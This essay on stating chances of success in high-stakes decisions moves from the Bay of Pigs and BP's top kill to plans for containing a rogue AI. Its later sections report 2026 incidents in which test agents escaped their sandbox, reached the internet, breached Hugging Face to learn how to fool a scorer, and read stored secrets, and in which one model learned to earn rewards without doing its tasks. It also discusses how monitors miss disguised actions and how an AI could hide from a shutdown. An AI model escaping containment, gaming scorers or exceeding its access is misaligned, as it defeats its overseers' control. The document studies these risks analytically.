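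A percentage would have prevented the misunderstanding about the word "fair", but it would not have solved another problem. The Chiefs had assessed a landing near the town of Trinidad, close to mountains where guerrillas were already operating, and the planners later moved the invasion to the swampy Zapata area, which had an airstrip. General Earle Wheeler, the director of the Joint Staff, told the inquiry that his staff could not have considered the new plan for more than 48 hours. He agreed that they had mostly carried over their earlier conclusions and adjusted them for the new beach.

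Wheeler recalled thinking that "this had less than a fair chance of success". He had just been describing how the exiles were supposed to escape through the swamps, so he may have meant the escape rather than the whole invasion. Officials made a further change that nobody assessed when they cancelled some of the air strikes planned for the day of the landing. McNamara said that neither he nor the Chiefs attended the meeting where this was decided. The February estimate had depended on successful air attacks, and Castro's remaining aircraft were able to attack the landing. A ship carrying much of the reserve ammunition sank off the beach.

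The inquiry's notes suggest that the trouble with the Chiefs' assessment was only partly what Friedman calls "a simple matter of semantics". Even a reader who understood the phrase perfectly would have had a 30 per cent estimate for a different landing.

McNamara gave three reasons for going ahead with a marginal plan. Bringing the exiles home would make the United States look unwilling to help people fight Communism. There would never be another chance to overthrow Castro without using Americans. If the landing failed, the survivors could fight on as guerrillas, so the world would not see a total defeat. Bissell had made similar points in February, warning that disappointed exiles would talk to the press and that this was the last opportunity.

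If these reasons were sound, they lowered the threshold, because they made calling off the invasion look worse and failure look less bad. Suppose overthrowing Castro was worth 100, calling off the invasion 0 and total defeat −60. A 30 per cent chance was then below the threshold of 37.5 per cent. If the possibility of guerrilla war raised the value of failure to −20, the threshold fell to about 17 per cent and 30 per cent was enough. The case for invading could therefore depend on the escape route. Wheeler, when asked whether anyone on the Joint Staff had studied it, said there had been no detailed study and they had accepted the area's reputation as guerrilla country. Castro's forces defeated the landing within three days and captured most of the men.

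### BP's top kill

In April 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and oil began pouring from BP's Macondo well about 1,500 metres below the surface of the Gulf of Mexico. One of BP's plans for stopping it was a "top kill", in which ships would pump heavy drilling mud into the top of the well faster than the oil could push it out. If enough mud stayed down, its weight would hold back the oil and engineers could seal the well with cement. Companies had used the method elsewhere but never at such a depth. BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, publicly put the chance of success at 60 to 70 per cent.

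BP began pumping on 26 May and announced three days later that the top kill had failed. It had made several tries by then and still had other methods left, so the top kill was not irreversible in the way a raid is. But the case shows how much a stated chance can depend on a quantity the speaker leaves out.

The faster oil flows, the harder it is to stop with mud. The official public estimate before the attempt was 5,000 barrels a day. The US Justice Department alleged in a 2012 criminal case that BP engineers had concluded before the attempt that the top kill was unlikely to succeed if the flow exceeded 15,000 barrels a day. On the second day of pumping, a government group released a preliminary estimate of 12,000 to 19,000. By August, government scientists had concluded that the well had released about 62,000 barrels a day at first and 53,000 by the time BP closed it in July. BP later pleaded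 guilty to obstructing Congress over what it had told legislators about the flow.

Hayward's figure could therefore have been reasonable for a leak of 5,000 barrels a day and far too high for the actual one. Suppose the method had a 65 per cent chance of working if the flow was below 15,000 barrels a day and 5 per cent if it was above. An engineer who thought the two cases were equally likely should have said 35 per cent. She should also have said that the chance depended on the flow rate, which would have given officials a strong reason to measure it first.

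A low chance of success might still have justified the attempt, since oil was flowing anyway and success would have ended the spill weeks earlier. The main danger was that pumping would damage the well. A less obvious risk was that a failure could be explained in more than one way. BP's engineers suspected that mud had escaped through damaged parts deep in the well. If so, closing the well at the top might force oil out through the seabed, so they were wary of trying. But the high flow rate could have explained the failure without any such damage. The well held when BP closed it with a tight cap on 15 July.

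### What a single result can show

A single result can only make some estimates more credible than others. Bin Laden's presence in the compound does not prove that the CIA team leader was right to say 95 per cent, nor does the collapse of the invasion of Cuba prove that the Chiefs were wrong to see a fair chance.

Suppose an observer of the Abbottabad debate had thought the 95 per cent estimate and a 50 per cent estimate equally likely to be the better judgement of the evidence. Learning that bin Laden was there should have raised her confidence in the 95 per cent estimate from 50 to about 66 per cent, while learning that he was absent should have lowered it to about 9 per cent. An adviser who gives an extreme estimate therefore loses much more credit by being wrong than she gains by being right.

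The failure at the Bay of Pigs is similarly weak evidence. Someone who thought Gray's 30 per cent and the workshop's 60 per cent equally plausible should be 64 per cent confident in the lower figure after learning that the invasion failed. That still leaves a 36 per cent chance that the higher figure was better, so the failure alone gives her little reason to dismiss the people who made the higher estimate.

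The details of what happened can be much more informative than the result. The measured flow at Macondo undermines Hayward's estimate far more than the failure does, because it shows the conditions for success were absent. In Cuba, the missing air strikes and the sunken ammunition ship show which assumptions failed. A success can also expose bad planning. If mud had plugged a well leaking 60,000 barrels a day, BP would have been lucky, and there would have been good reason to doubt its next estimate.

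Friedman and Zeckhauser quote the decision analyst Ronald Howard, who told his students to distinguish good decisions from good outcomes. For Howard, a good decision is consistent with the options a person sees, her information and her preferences. Friedman and Zeckhauser apply this to the Abbottabad raid, accepting that it went well but criticising the discussion that preceded it. By the same standard, the invasion's failure does not prove that Kennedy chose badly. If he would have refused a 30 per cent chance and approved because he took "fair" to mean 60 per cent, he made a mistake, and a successful invasion would only have hidden it.

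These four decisions can show how a number lost its meaning as it passed from the person who made it to the person who used it, but they are too few to show whether presidents' advisers or oil engineers tend to be overconfident.

### Famous cases and later memories

The four decisions are also a biased sample, because people remember operations for their results. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Bay of Pigs Invasion* reports a survey in which historians ranked the invasion the thirteenth-worst foreign policy decision in American history. Writers on probability return to the invasion because it failed, and to the Abbottabad raid partly because bin Laden was there.

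Selection of this kind can make accurate estimates look badly wrong. Imagine that governments approve 100 operations, each with a true 70 per cent chance of success, and that 70 succeed. If historians write about 20 of the failures and 10 of the successes, their readers will see a success rate of 33 per cent and conclude that the planners were far too confident. If historians favoured successes instead, the planners would look too cautious. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, told NPR that the American victory at the Battle of Midway had been a 5 per cent chance. People remember Midway because the Americans won, but they don't discuss the many unlikely victories that never happened.

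Refused operations are even harder to study. Al-Kibar is an exception because Israel bombed the site and Hayden published a memoir. When a president turns down a raid and nothing follows, the public may never learn that anyone proposed it, and nobody can find out whether it would have worked. A collection of famous decisions will therefore include too few refusals.

The details of the surviving cases also change as people remember and retell them. Accounts of the Abbottabad meeting disagree on the highest estimate (90 or 95 per cent), the lowest (30 or 40 per cent) and Obama's conclusion (50-50 or 55-45). These small differences matter to anyone trying to work out an average or a threshold. The accounts are also not fully independent, since Friedman, Zeckhauser and Kay all rely on the same book by the journalist Mark Bowden.

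Gray's figure of three in ten is less well supported than its fame suggests. The Chiefs' memorandum contains the phrase but no percentage. In *War and Chance*, Friedman traces the number to an interview that Gray gave the historian Peter Wyden about fifteen years after the invasion. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* repeats a figure of 25 per cent from a book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. When he spoke to Wyden, Gray knew that the invasion had failed, so he had an obvious reason to remember having been doubtful. The warnings in the memorandum make his account believable but do not confirm the exact figure.

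The same caution applies to McNamara's word "marginal", which he used when speaking to the inquiry about two weeks after the defeat. The notes of that session are not verbatim. The people present for the inquiry included Allen Dulles, whose CIA had planned the invasion, and Admiral Arleigh Burke, one of the Joint Chiefs who had reviewed it. Kennedy also remembered events in a way that favored him. He complained that the Chiefs "had just sat there nodding", although their written assessment listed many doubts.

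Secrecy had discouraged written documents before the invasion, and McNamara told the inquiry that he would no longer allow decisions that were not based on them. A company facing a rogue AI would have a similar reason to keep its plans off its network, but it could still write the estimate on paper and lock it away. The record would need the date, the version of the plan, the definition of success, the conditions the estimate assumes and the leaders' threshold. If engineers later changed the plan, as the invasion's planners did when they moved the landing from Trinidad to Zapata, the company could see from the old record that it needed a new estimate.

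## Studies and exercises on stopping a rogue AI

The planners of the Abbottabad raid and the Bay of Pigs invasion could learn from earlier raids and landings. As far as the public knows, nobody has had to stop an AI system that has spread around the world, so there are no past attempts to count. Researchers have instead worked out in theory what an attempt would require, and have watched officials respond to simulated crises.

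Vermeer's paper on last-resort measures (RAND, PE-A4361-1, November 2025) assumes a rogue AI that is already global or soon will be, and that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the American government. Vermeer looked for measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He examined a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and the release of specialised AI tools. He left out physical strikes on power stations and computing sites because they would be hard to carry out globally. He also left out local steps such as cutting off a data centre's electricity, although he expects those to be an important part of any overall strategy.

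Vermeer describes these measures' chances of success in words and gives no overall probability for any of them. He writes that it "may be extremely unlikely" that all the conditions for the pulse can be met, and that unilateral global action has "a low likelihood of success". A leader could not compare either phrase with a numerical threshold, and she might misread them the way Kennedy misread "a fair chance".

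### The electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes in space produces an electromagnetic pulse over a wide area below. The fastest part of the pulse creates high voltages in wires and circuits. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, which can destroy small components. A slower part can damage long power lines. The attack would aim to destroy the computers running the AI, or at least their electricity supply. Vermeer argues that it would make sense only if four conditions were all met.

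**The pulse must do enough damage.** Buildings weaken it: metal siding without windows reduces the field inside to a tenth, and concrete and masonry also reduce it, so large data centres may be among the better protected targets. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity. Laboratories can expose equipment to strong fields, but they cannot reproduce the real mixture of buildings, cables and machines. Vermeer sees no practical way to learn the overall effect without setting off a real pulse. Any estimate of the damage is therefore uncertain, and further research cannot settle it before the pulse is used.

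**There must be enough warheads.** A single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000, an area roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The atmosphere also needs time to recover after each explosion, and nobody knows how long. Planners could see what the first explosions had done during the gaps, but the AI and other governments would also have time to react.

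**The pulse must weaken the AI more than it weakens people's ability to fight back.** People would lose computers, communications and electricity that they might need to fight whatever survived. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, the attack could leave it in a stronger position than before.

Success depends on other nuclear powers not retaliating. The United States would be using nuclear weapons to cripple other countries' infrastructure. Unless it communicated credibly with their governments beforehand, they would see what looked like the start of a nuclear war and might respond with nuclear weapons.

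Suppose the four conditions are independent and each has a 70 per cent chance of holding. The 70 per cent is invented, and neither Vermeer nor RAND has published such figures. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. For an even chance overall, each condition would need a probability of about 84 per cent.

The conditions are probably not independent. A pulse strong enough to wreck shielded data centres would also wreck more of the equipment that people depend on, so meeting the first condition makes the third less likely. The first and second may hold or fail together, because if a weaker field did enough damage, each warhead would affect a larger area and fewer would be needed. If each of the four conditions has a 70 per cent chance of being met, the chance that all four are met could be anywhere from zero to 70 per cent, and planners cannot narrow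 that range without knowing how the conditions are related.

Multiplying the chances of all four conditions also combines whether the pulse would disable the AI with whether people would be better off afterwards. Only the first two conditions concern disabling the AI, and at 70 per cent each they give a 49 per cent chance. A planner could truthfully report either that figure or the 24 per cent for all four, so a leader would have to ask which one she had been given.

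Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. If people know where the AI is running, they can cut the power to those sites, which would do far less damage than the pulse. They would be most tempted to use the pulse when they don't know where the AI is, but they would then have to cover the most ground, with the most warheads and the greatest risk of retaliation.

### Shutting down the internet

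The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself further and to keep its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three methods, which a government could combine.

| Method | What it would require | How the AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Make the main networks stop announcing routes for data | Simultaneous control of nearly all the large backbone providers, most of them probably outside the United States | Find routes through smaller or private networks |
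| Shut down the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Control of the 12 organisations that run them | Use numerical addresses directly, or stored copies of the records |
| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and near-unanimous international agreement | Use satellites, private cables and connections within countries |

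The second method may be the easiest for the United States, where nine of the 12 organisations are based. The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Even if all 12 cooperated, most lookups would keep working for about a day because other servers keep copies of the records. Website names exist mainly for people's convenience, so the shutdown could cut people off while a capable AI kept using the numerical addresses. This danger resembles the third condition for the pulse.

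Whether the third method would succeed depends on the aim. Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet in any useful time, because there are more than a thousand exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. But a few sites carry much of the traffic, so disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points along with important groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. That might count as success if the aim was to slow the AI for a week, but not if it was to isolate every copy.

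Any of these methods would cause severe collateral damage, because finance, traffic control, public safety, industrial plants and armed forces all use the internet. Vermeer judges that the first two may be feasible for a time, although a clever AI might defeat them, and that the third is probably infeasible without rebuilding parts of the network in advance. None of the methods would erase any copies of the AI, so people would still have to find and remove them, and organise the search without the internet.

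### Using AI tools against a rogue AI

The remaining option is to release software that fights the AI on the machines it has taken over. One version is "digital vermin", an idea Vermeer credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves rapidly and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. Another version is a "hunter/killer" AI that would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

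Both would need to break into computers and keep running there. Vermeer considers this achievable, since a rogue AI that had spread worldwide would already have shown that software could do it. He is less sure that digital vermin could adapt fast enough to survive an intelligent opponent. Both might also need a built-in way for people to switch them off after the crisis, but the rogue AI could find and use it first.

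The hunter/killer must be able to beat the rogue AI while staying under human control, which is the main difficulty. These requirements may conflict, because restrictions that keep it safe could make it too weak to win. It would have one large advantage in computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal capacity from scattered machines. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to be effective than the pulse or the shutdown, and they would do less direct damage to infrastructure. But they remain speculative, and a tool that escaped control would be a second rogue AI.

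He suggests using the three options in layers, with AI tools first, an internet shutdown next and the pulse as a last resort. The order matters because the tools would need the network to reach infected machines, so a shutdown would stop them too. A pulse might then destroy the data centres they ran on. Planners therefore could not combine the layers' chances of success as if they were independent.

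### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Vermeer also helped design Robot Insurgency, the cyberattack exercise described earlier. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with a different group each time. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, ranging from senior leaders to staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth run had government experience, while nine of the 12 in the third were junior analysts.

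Each two-hour session had two turns. In the first, an attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks had occurred in other countries. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

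Players in every run wanted to shut down machines the attackers might be using, but doubted that the government could do this on a wide scale. Many of the robots might have come from abroad, so officials would need help from foreign manufacturers as well as American companies. Some players thought off switches would have to be physically part of the machines, because an attacker could disable a software switch. They asked for ways to shut down only the most dangerous systems, and for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect first.

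Players also asked for estimates of what emergency measures would achieve and what harm they would cause. Without these estimates, they could not compare a shutdown with the attack it was meant to stop. They lacked the chance of success and the values of the outcomes, which the threshold formula requires. According to Smith and colleagues, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as far as they had in the second turn. Players still looked for ways to counterattack, from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

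These players said that if they could not tell whether more attacks were coming, they would favour more aggressive action and accept more disruption to prevent them. The officials in the War College experiment tended instead to want more information before acting. The two groups may have differed because they expected different things to happen if they waited. Expecting a second attack makes waiting less attractive, which lowers the threshold for acting.

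In the first turn, players could not settle who was responsible, so they looked for what they called "no-regret" options, which would be useful whatever the answer. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. RAND researchers have since argued for similar priorities in national strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend measures that would help avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and leave leaders more options later. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, calls for resilience to be a core part of AI strategy.

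"No regret" is a slight exaggeration, since isolating a clean data centre needlessly interrupts its customers' work. But if isolating an infected centre does ten times as much good as isolating a clean one does harm, the rule doctors use to decide on treatment would justify isolation when the chance of infection is above about 9 per cent. A government could isolate a centre without knowing whether criminals, a foreign state or an AI had caused the infection, but it would need much better evidence to justify retaliating against a foreign state.

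### A shutdown that came too late

A participant in another exercise, held in Washington and based on the fictional forecast *AI 2027*, described a game in which the AI went rogue so obviously that the players had as clear a warning as they could have hoped for. They agreed on an international shutdown and unplugged the servers. But they took a few months of game time to secure everything, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would outmanoeuvre its opponents and find a way to expand.

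The participant added that the shutdown had also switched off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on a hunter/killer AI. A government that shuts down all large AI systems may lose its best means of finding the rogue AI's remaining copies, unless it has kept a trusted system ready on isolated machines.

The account describes a plausible way for a shutdown to fail, but it is one person's recollection and weak evidence of how likely that failure is. The players lost because they judged that the hidden AI would win, and nobody tested that judgement against a real system. A group that thought a few computers could not support a dangerous AI might have made the same moves and concluded that it had won.

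### What an exercise can measure

The Robot Insurgency runs could not produce a success rate, because RAND had written both turns in advance. Whatever the players recommended in the first turn, they learned in the second that the agents had spread. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. They ran the exercise to find out which judgements the players struggled with and what tools or plans the players wanted.

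Even if the organisers had let the players win or lose, four results would have told them little. A plan that works half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of failing four times in a row. The exercise by Smith and colleagues belongs to a larger RAND series, which included 26 games on five other scenarios between June 2025 and February 2026. More games would reduce this problem without solving it. If a scenario gives the AI too much or too little ability, every game that uses it will repeat the mistake, so even a hundred games would only measure how often players beat the AI that the designers imagined.

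Exercises are much better at revealing missing information. When every group asks who launched the attack and changes its plans depending on whom it suspects, the organisers learn that attribution could affect a real decision. When players order a shutdown and discover that nobody knows which companies to call, they have found a gap that officials can start to fill the next day. Both findings are useful even if the scenario is unlikely. The exercises cannot show how much each missing fact is worth, since that also depends on how probable the different answers are and how much harm a mistake would do.

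RAND plans to run the scenario again with some of the missing tools, such as a way to identify the attacker quickly. If the organisers gave a tool to only some groups, chosen at random, they could measure how it affects players' decisions, but not whether those decisions would stop an AI.

AI companies also run exercises, but with different aims. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, describes executives privately rehearsing the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a large cyberattack. They plan for worst-case scenarios but focus on educating members of Congress, who may legislate quickly after such an event. OpenAI says it does not treat the scenarios in its preparedness exercises as inevitable. The report mentions proposals to require a kill switch on advanced AI and notes that experts doubt anyone could turn off all AI systems, but it does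 not estimate the chance that a shutdown would succeed.

### Putting numbers on control

Some researchers want numerical estimates of success, not just verbal judgements. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities from a conference of more than a hundred participants from 11 countries. It suggests combining several ways of controlling an AI and trying to "quantify their joint success probability". One example is a chain of supervision in which less capable systems oversee more capable ones.

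The word "joint" matters because safeguards, like the response team's two deletion tools, can share weaknesses. Suppose each of three monitors would catch 80 per cent of an AI's harmful actions on its own. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8 per cent of harmful actions get past all three. But the actions that one monitor misses may be the best disguised, and so harder for the others to catch. If each later monitor catches only half of the actions that reach it, 5 per cent get through, about six times as many. This difference would show up only if the monitors were tested together.

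Researchers can measure control of a supervised model better than they can measure a global shutdown. They can ask a model to attempt something forbidden, record whether the monitors stop it, and repeat the test thousands of times. The resulting success rate applies to the model they tested, and could be too high for a more capable model or for one that recognised the test and behaved well until it ended. Because the tests cover only systems still under supervision, a response team could not use that rate to estimate its chance of removing copies that had already escaped.

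Song and colleagues also call for research on escaped or resisting systems, but they describe open problems rather than results. It is hard to build an off switch for a system that runs in many places, and some systems do work, such as driving, that another system must take over safely before they stop. Researchers also need to check whether emergency procedures can withstand human error and AI systems that might exploit them. The recommendation to quantify success is therefore a sensible research goal, but it doesn't show that the numbers already exist.

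### Improving the odds before a crisis

Vermeer, who is pessimistic about the emergency options, assumed that the United States would have to act alone and quickly, which ruled out anything that required long negotiations. He concludes that if governments and companies negotiated before a crisis, they could respond together with local and national measures that would do less damage. In the invented calculation for the pulse, an agreement with other nuclear powers that raised the chance of avoiding retaliation from 70 to 95 per cent would raise the overall figure from 24 to 33 per cent. The agreement might also make the pulse unnecessary, because those governments could cut the power to their own data centres.

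*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) develops this approach further. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on other RAND work, so his broad agreement with Vermeer is not independent confirmation. He distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, and argues that people can prepare now so that regaining control in the second kind would be costly rather than impossible. Two of his examples are robots that stop working unless people regularly renew a cryptographic permission built into the hardware, and power stations that staff can always shut down by hand. Neither requires people to outthink the AI during the crisis, but he admits that both need much more technical work.

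*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post, responds to RAND's hope of protecting infrastructure against a superintelligent AI. It points out that defences able to stop such an AI from doing harm would also protect people from a hostile state or a single company that controlled one. This is an argument for funding such defences even if a rogue AI seems unlikely.

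Preparation can also reduce the harm done by the response itself. Gruetzemacher recommends plans for supplying food, medicine and electricity during a shutdown, partly because leaders will be more willing to order one if they expect people to survive it. Like the company's fallback, such plans lower the chance of success needed to justify acting. Suppose an uncontained AI would do 100 units of further damage, and containment would do 40 units whether or not it worked. If successful containment would prevent all of the AI's further damage and a failed attempt would prevent none of it, the threshold is the damage from containment divided by the damage from the AI. A government should then act only if the chance of success is above 40 per cent. If food stocks and backup power cut the damage from containment to 20 units, the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

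Gruetzemacher's own rule is that a government should take drastic measures once the damage from the incident is roughly equal to the damage the measures would cause. By the same formula, this works only if the measures are almost certain to succeed. If the AI would do 50 units of damage and containment 40, the threshold is an 80 per cent chance of success. If the chance were only 24 per cent, the AI would have to do more than four times as much damage as containment to justify containment.

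Gruetzemacher also warns that containing an AI does not remove it. An AI that expected a shutdown might split its weights among many household devices and leave behind a small program that could monitor the news and reassemble the AI at signs that the authorities were restoring the network. The authorities would therefore need to remove the threat before lifting the restrictions, and the harm from containment would grow while they searched. If they could not be sure that every copy was gone, they might have to replace computers and network equipment or keep some restrictions indefinitely. An estimate of C based on a three-day shutdown could be far too low.

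He thinks that visible preparation might deter an AI from trying to take control, because it would be less likely to succeed. This fits the earlier point that a system has less reason to resist when resistance seldom works. But the argument depends on how the AI weighs its chances, and he doesn't test it. For accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading during a crash. These need to be quick to reset because some alarms will be false. He considers them generally unsuitable for wide-scale shutdowns of power or other critical infrastructure, where a false alarm could be catastrophic.

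People can reset a circuit breaker, so they can test it repeatedly. A company could disconnect one data centre in a drill every month and record how often it succeeded and how long it took. After 30 drills, it would have evidence about one part of its plan. Gruetzemacher does not cover how people would detect and verify an incident, or work out how governments would coordinate across borders. The company's drills would not test these steps either, because everyone taking part would already know which data centre to disconnect and have permission to do it.

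## How AI companies responded to the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI had to contain some agents that had escaped during a test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. They were running on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the test. This was far easier than containing the worldwide escape Vermeer studied, but nearly twelve days passed between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and OpenAI's first move to stop them.

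### A repair that lasted two days

The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had been getting around both limits since May. They left notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, and by 26 May some had used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed part of this at about the same time.

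On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the store, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI rebuilt the store and closed the route the agents had used. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

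OpenAI's timeline records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, soon after the rebuild. Three failures are weak evidence that later attempts would also fail, though they may have encouraged anyone who saw them. The agents had already found more than one way through the store, so closing the latest route gave little reason to think they would not find another.

OpenAI's leaders of incident response did not know how important the agents' message board had become, although other staff had seen parts of it. The situation was the same as that of Friedman and Zeckhauser's analysts, who had each learned of a different sign of an attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

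### Who stopped the attack

Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks impossible to solve as intended. They were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

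The attack weakened considerably early on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at once for reasons METR does not know. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July and announced the breach three days later. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. Containment of this kind is an example of the "no-regret" measures that players in the Robot Insurgency exercise had looked for.

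OpenAI's own response began with an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, so it did not stop that attack. OpenAI found the connection to the attack the next day. The response did stop other agents, which were using a stolen key left behind by earlier agents to help them move through OpenAI's systems. Responders began ending the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of an underlying machine.

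### Deciding that the agents were contained

On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages, and blocked the test from running. They wiped the machines they knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole affected cluster. Rebuilding was safer because it did not require them to find everything the agents had left behind, and the forgotten key had just shown how easily a search could miss something.

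By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the main model's family was shut down. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another saved version from the same family that was still handling a little traffic. The staff's report had therefore been wrong for six days, even though OpenAI was searching its own computers with its own staff. A team looking for copies on other people's computers would probably miss more.

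In its account, OpenAI explains what it shut down and rebuilt, but doesn't give the chance that these measures had worked or name a test it had to pass before calling the agents contained. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings for OpenAI. METR had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned fixes, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the agents' records. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it, though it found no case of this.

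There is therefore much better outside evidence about what the agents did than about whether OpenAI contained them. The Decoder reports that METR had also wanted independent investigators to examine whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably deal with the causes of an incident.

### OpenAI's pause and restart

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several pauses. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold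 longer.

The breach was one of OpenAI's two stated reasons for the pause. The other was Astra, an unreleased model that had not taken part in the breach but might be able to attack well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported on 7 August that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI nevertheless told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). Because OpenAI gave two reasons, nobody outside the company can tell whether either alone would have caused the pause.

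OpenAI said the pause had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company first put new safety and security requirements in place. This condition depends on what the company had installed rather than on how far the risk had fallen. It is easy to check, but a list of completed repairs would also have supported the restart on 7 July.

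In the same post, OpenAI says it believes Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". "Sufficiently" implies a threshold, and the post does not give one as a number, but it does include test results. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and left tempting targets nearby. Astra never tried to reach the targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of the tests.

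These results are good evidence that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol in such tests, but they do not estimate the chance that Astra's safeguards will prevent serious harm. A result of zero is also stronger evidence when there are more tests. A model that misbehaves 1 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 tests without misbehaving. In July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and at that rate 20,000 agents would make 200 attempts to misbehave.

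OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the July breach if the test agents had been running with them. That may well be true, since the agents were deliberately run with fewer restrictions. But the same safeguards may not stop a different attack. The repairs of 5 and 6 July closed the route that agents had used in June, and the agents found another.

### Anthropic's halts

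On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside evaluator had left the connection open by mistake. The UK AI Security Institute reported its own incident a few days later.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic resumed its internal tests once it had added stronger isolation and a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside tests resumed under new rules for evaluators. By 31 August most of the paused training was running again, but some training environments were still awaiting human review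 and others an updated monitor. These conditions are more specific than OpenAI's because each identifies what is missing, but both companies' conditions describe work to finish, not how low the risk must be.

Anthropic had slowed its work earlier in the year for other reasons. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. It went back to a version saved before the behaviour began. In April it stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments and repaired those before using them again.

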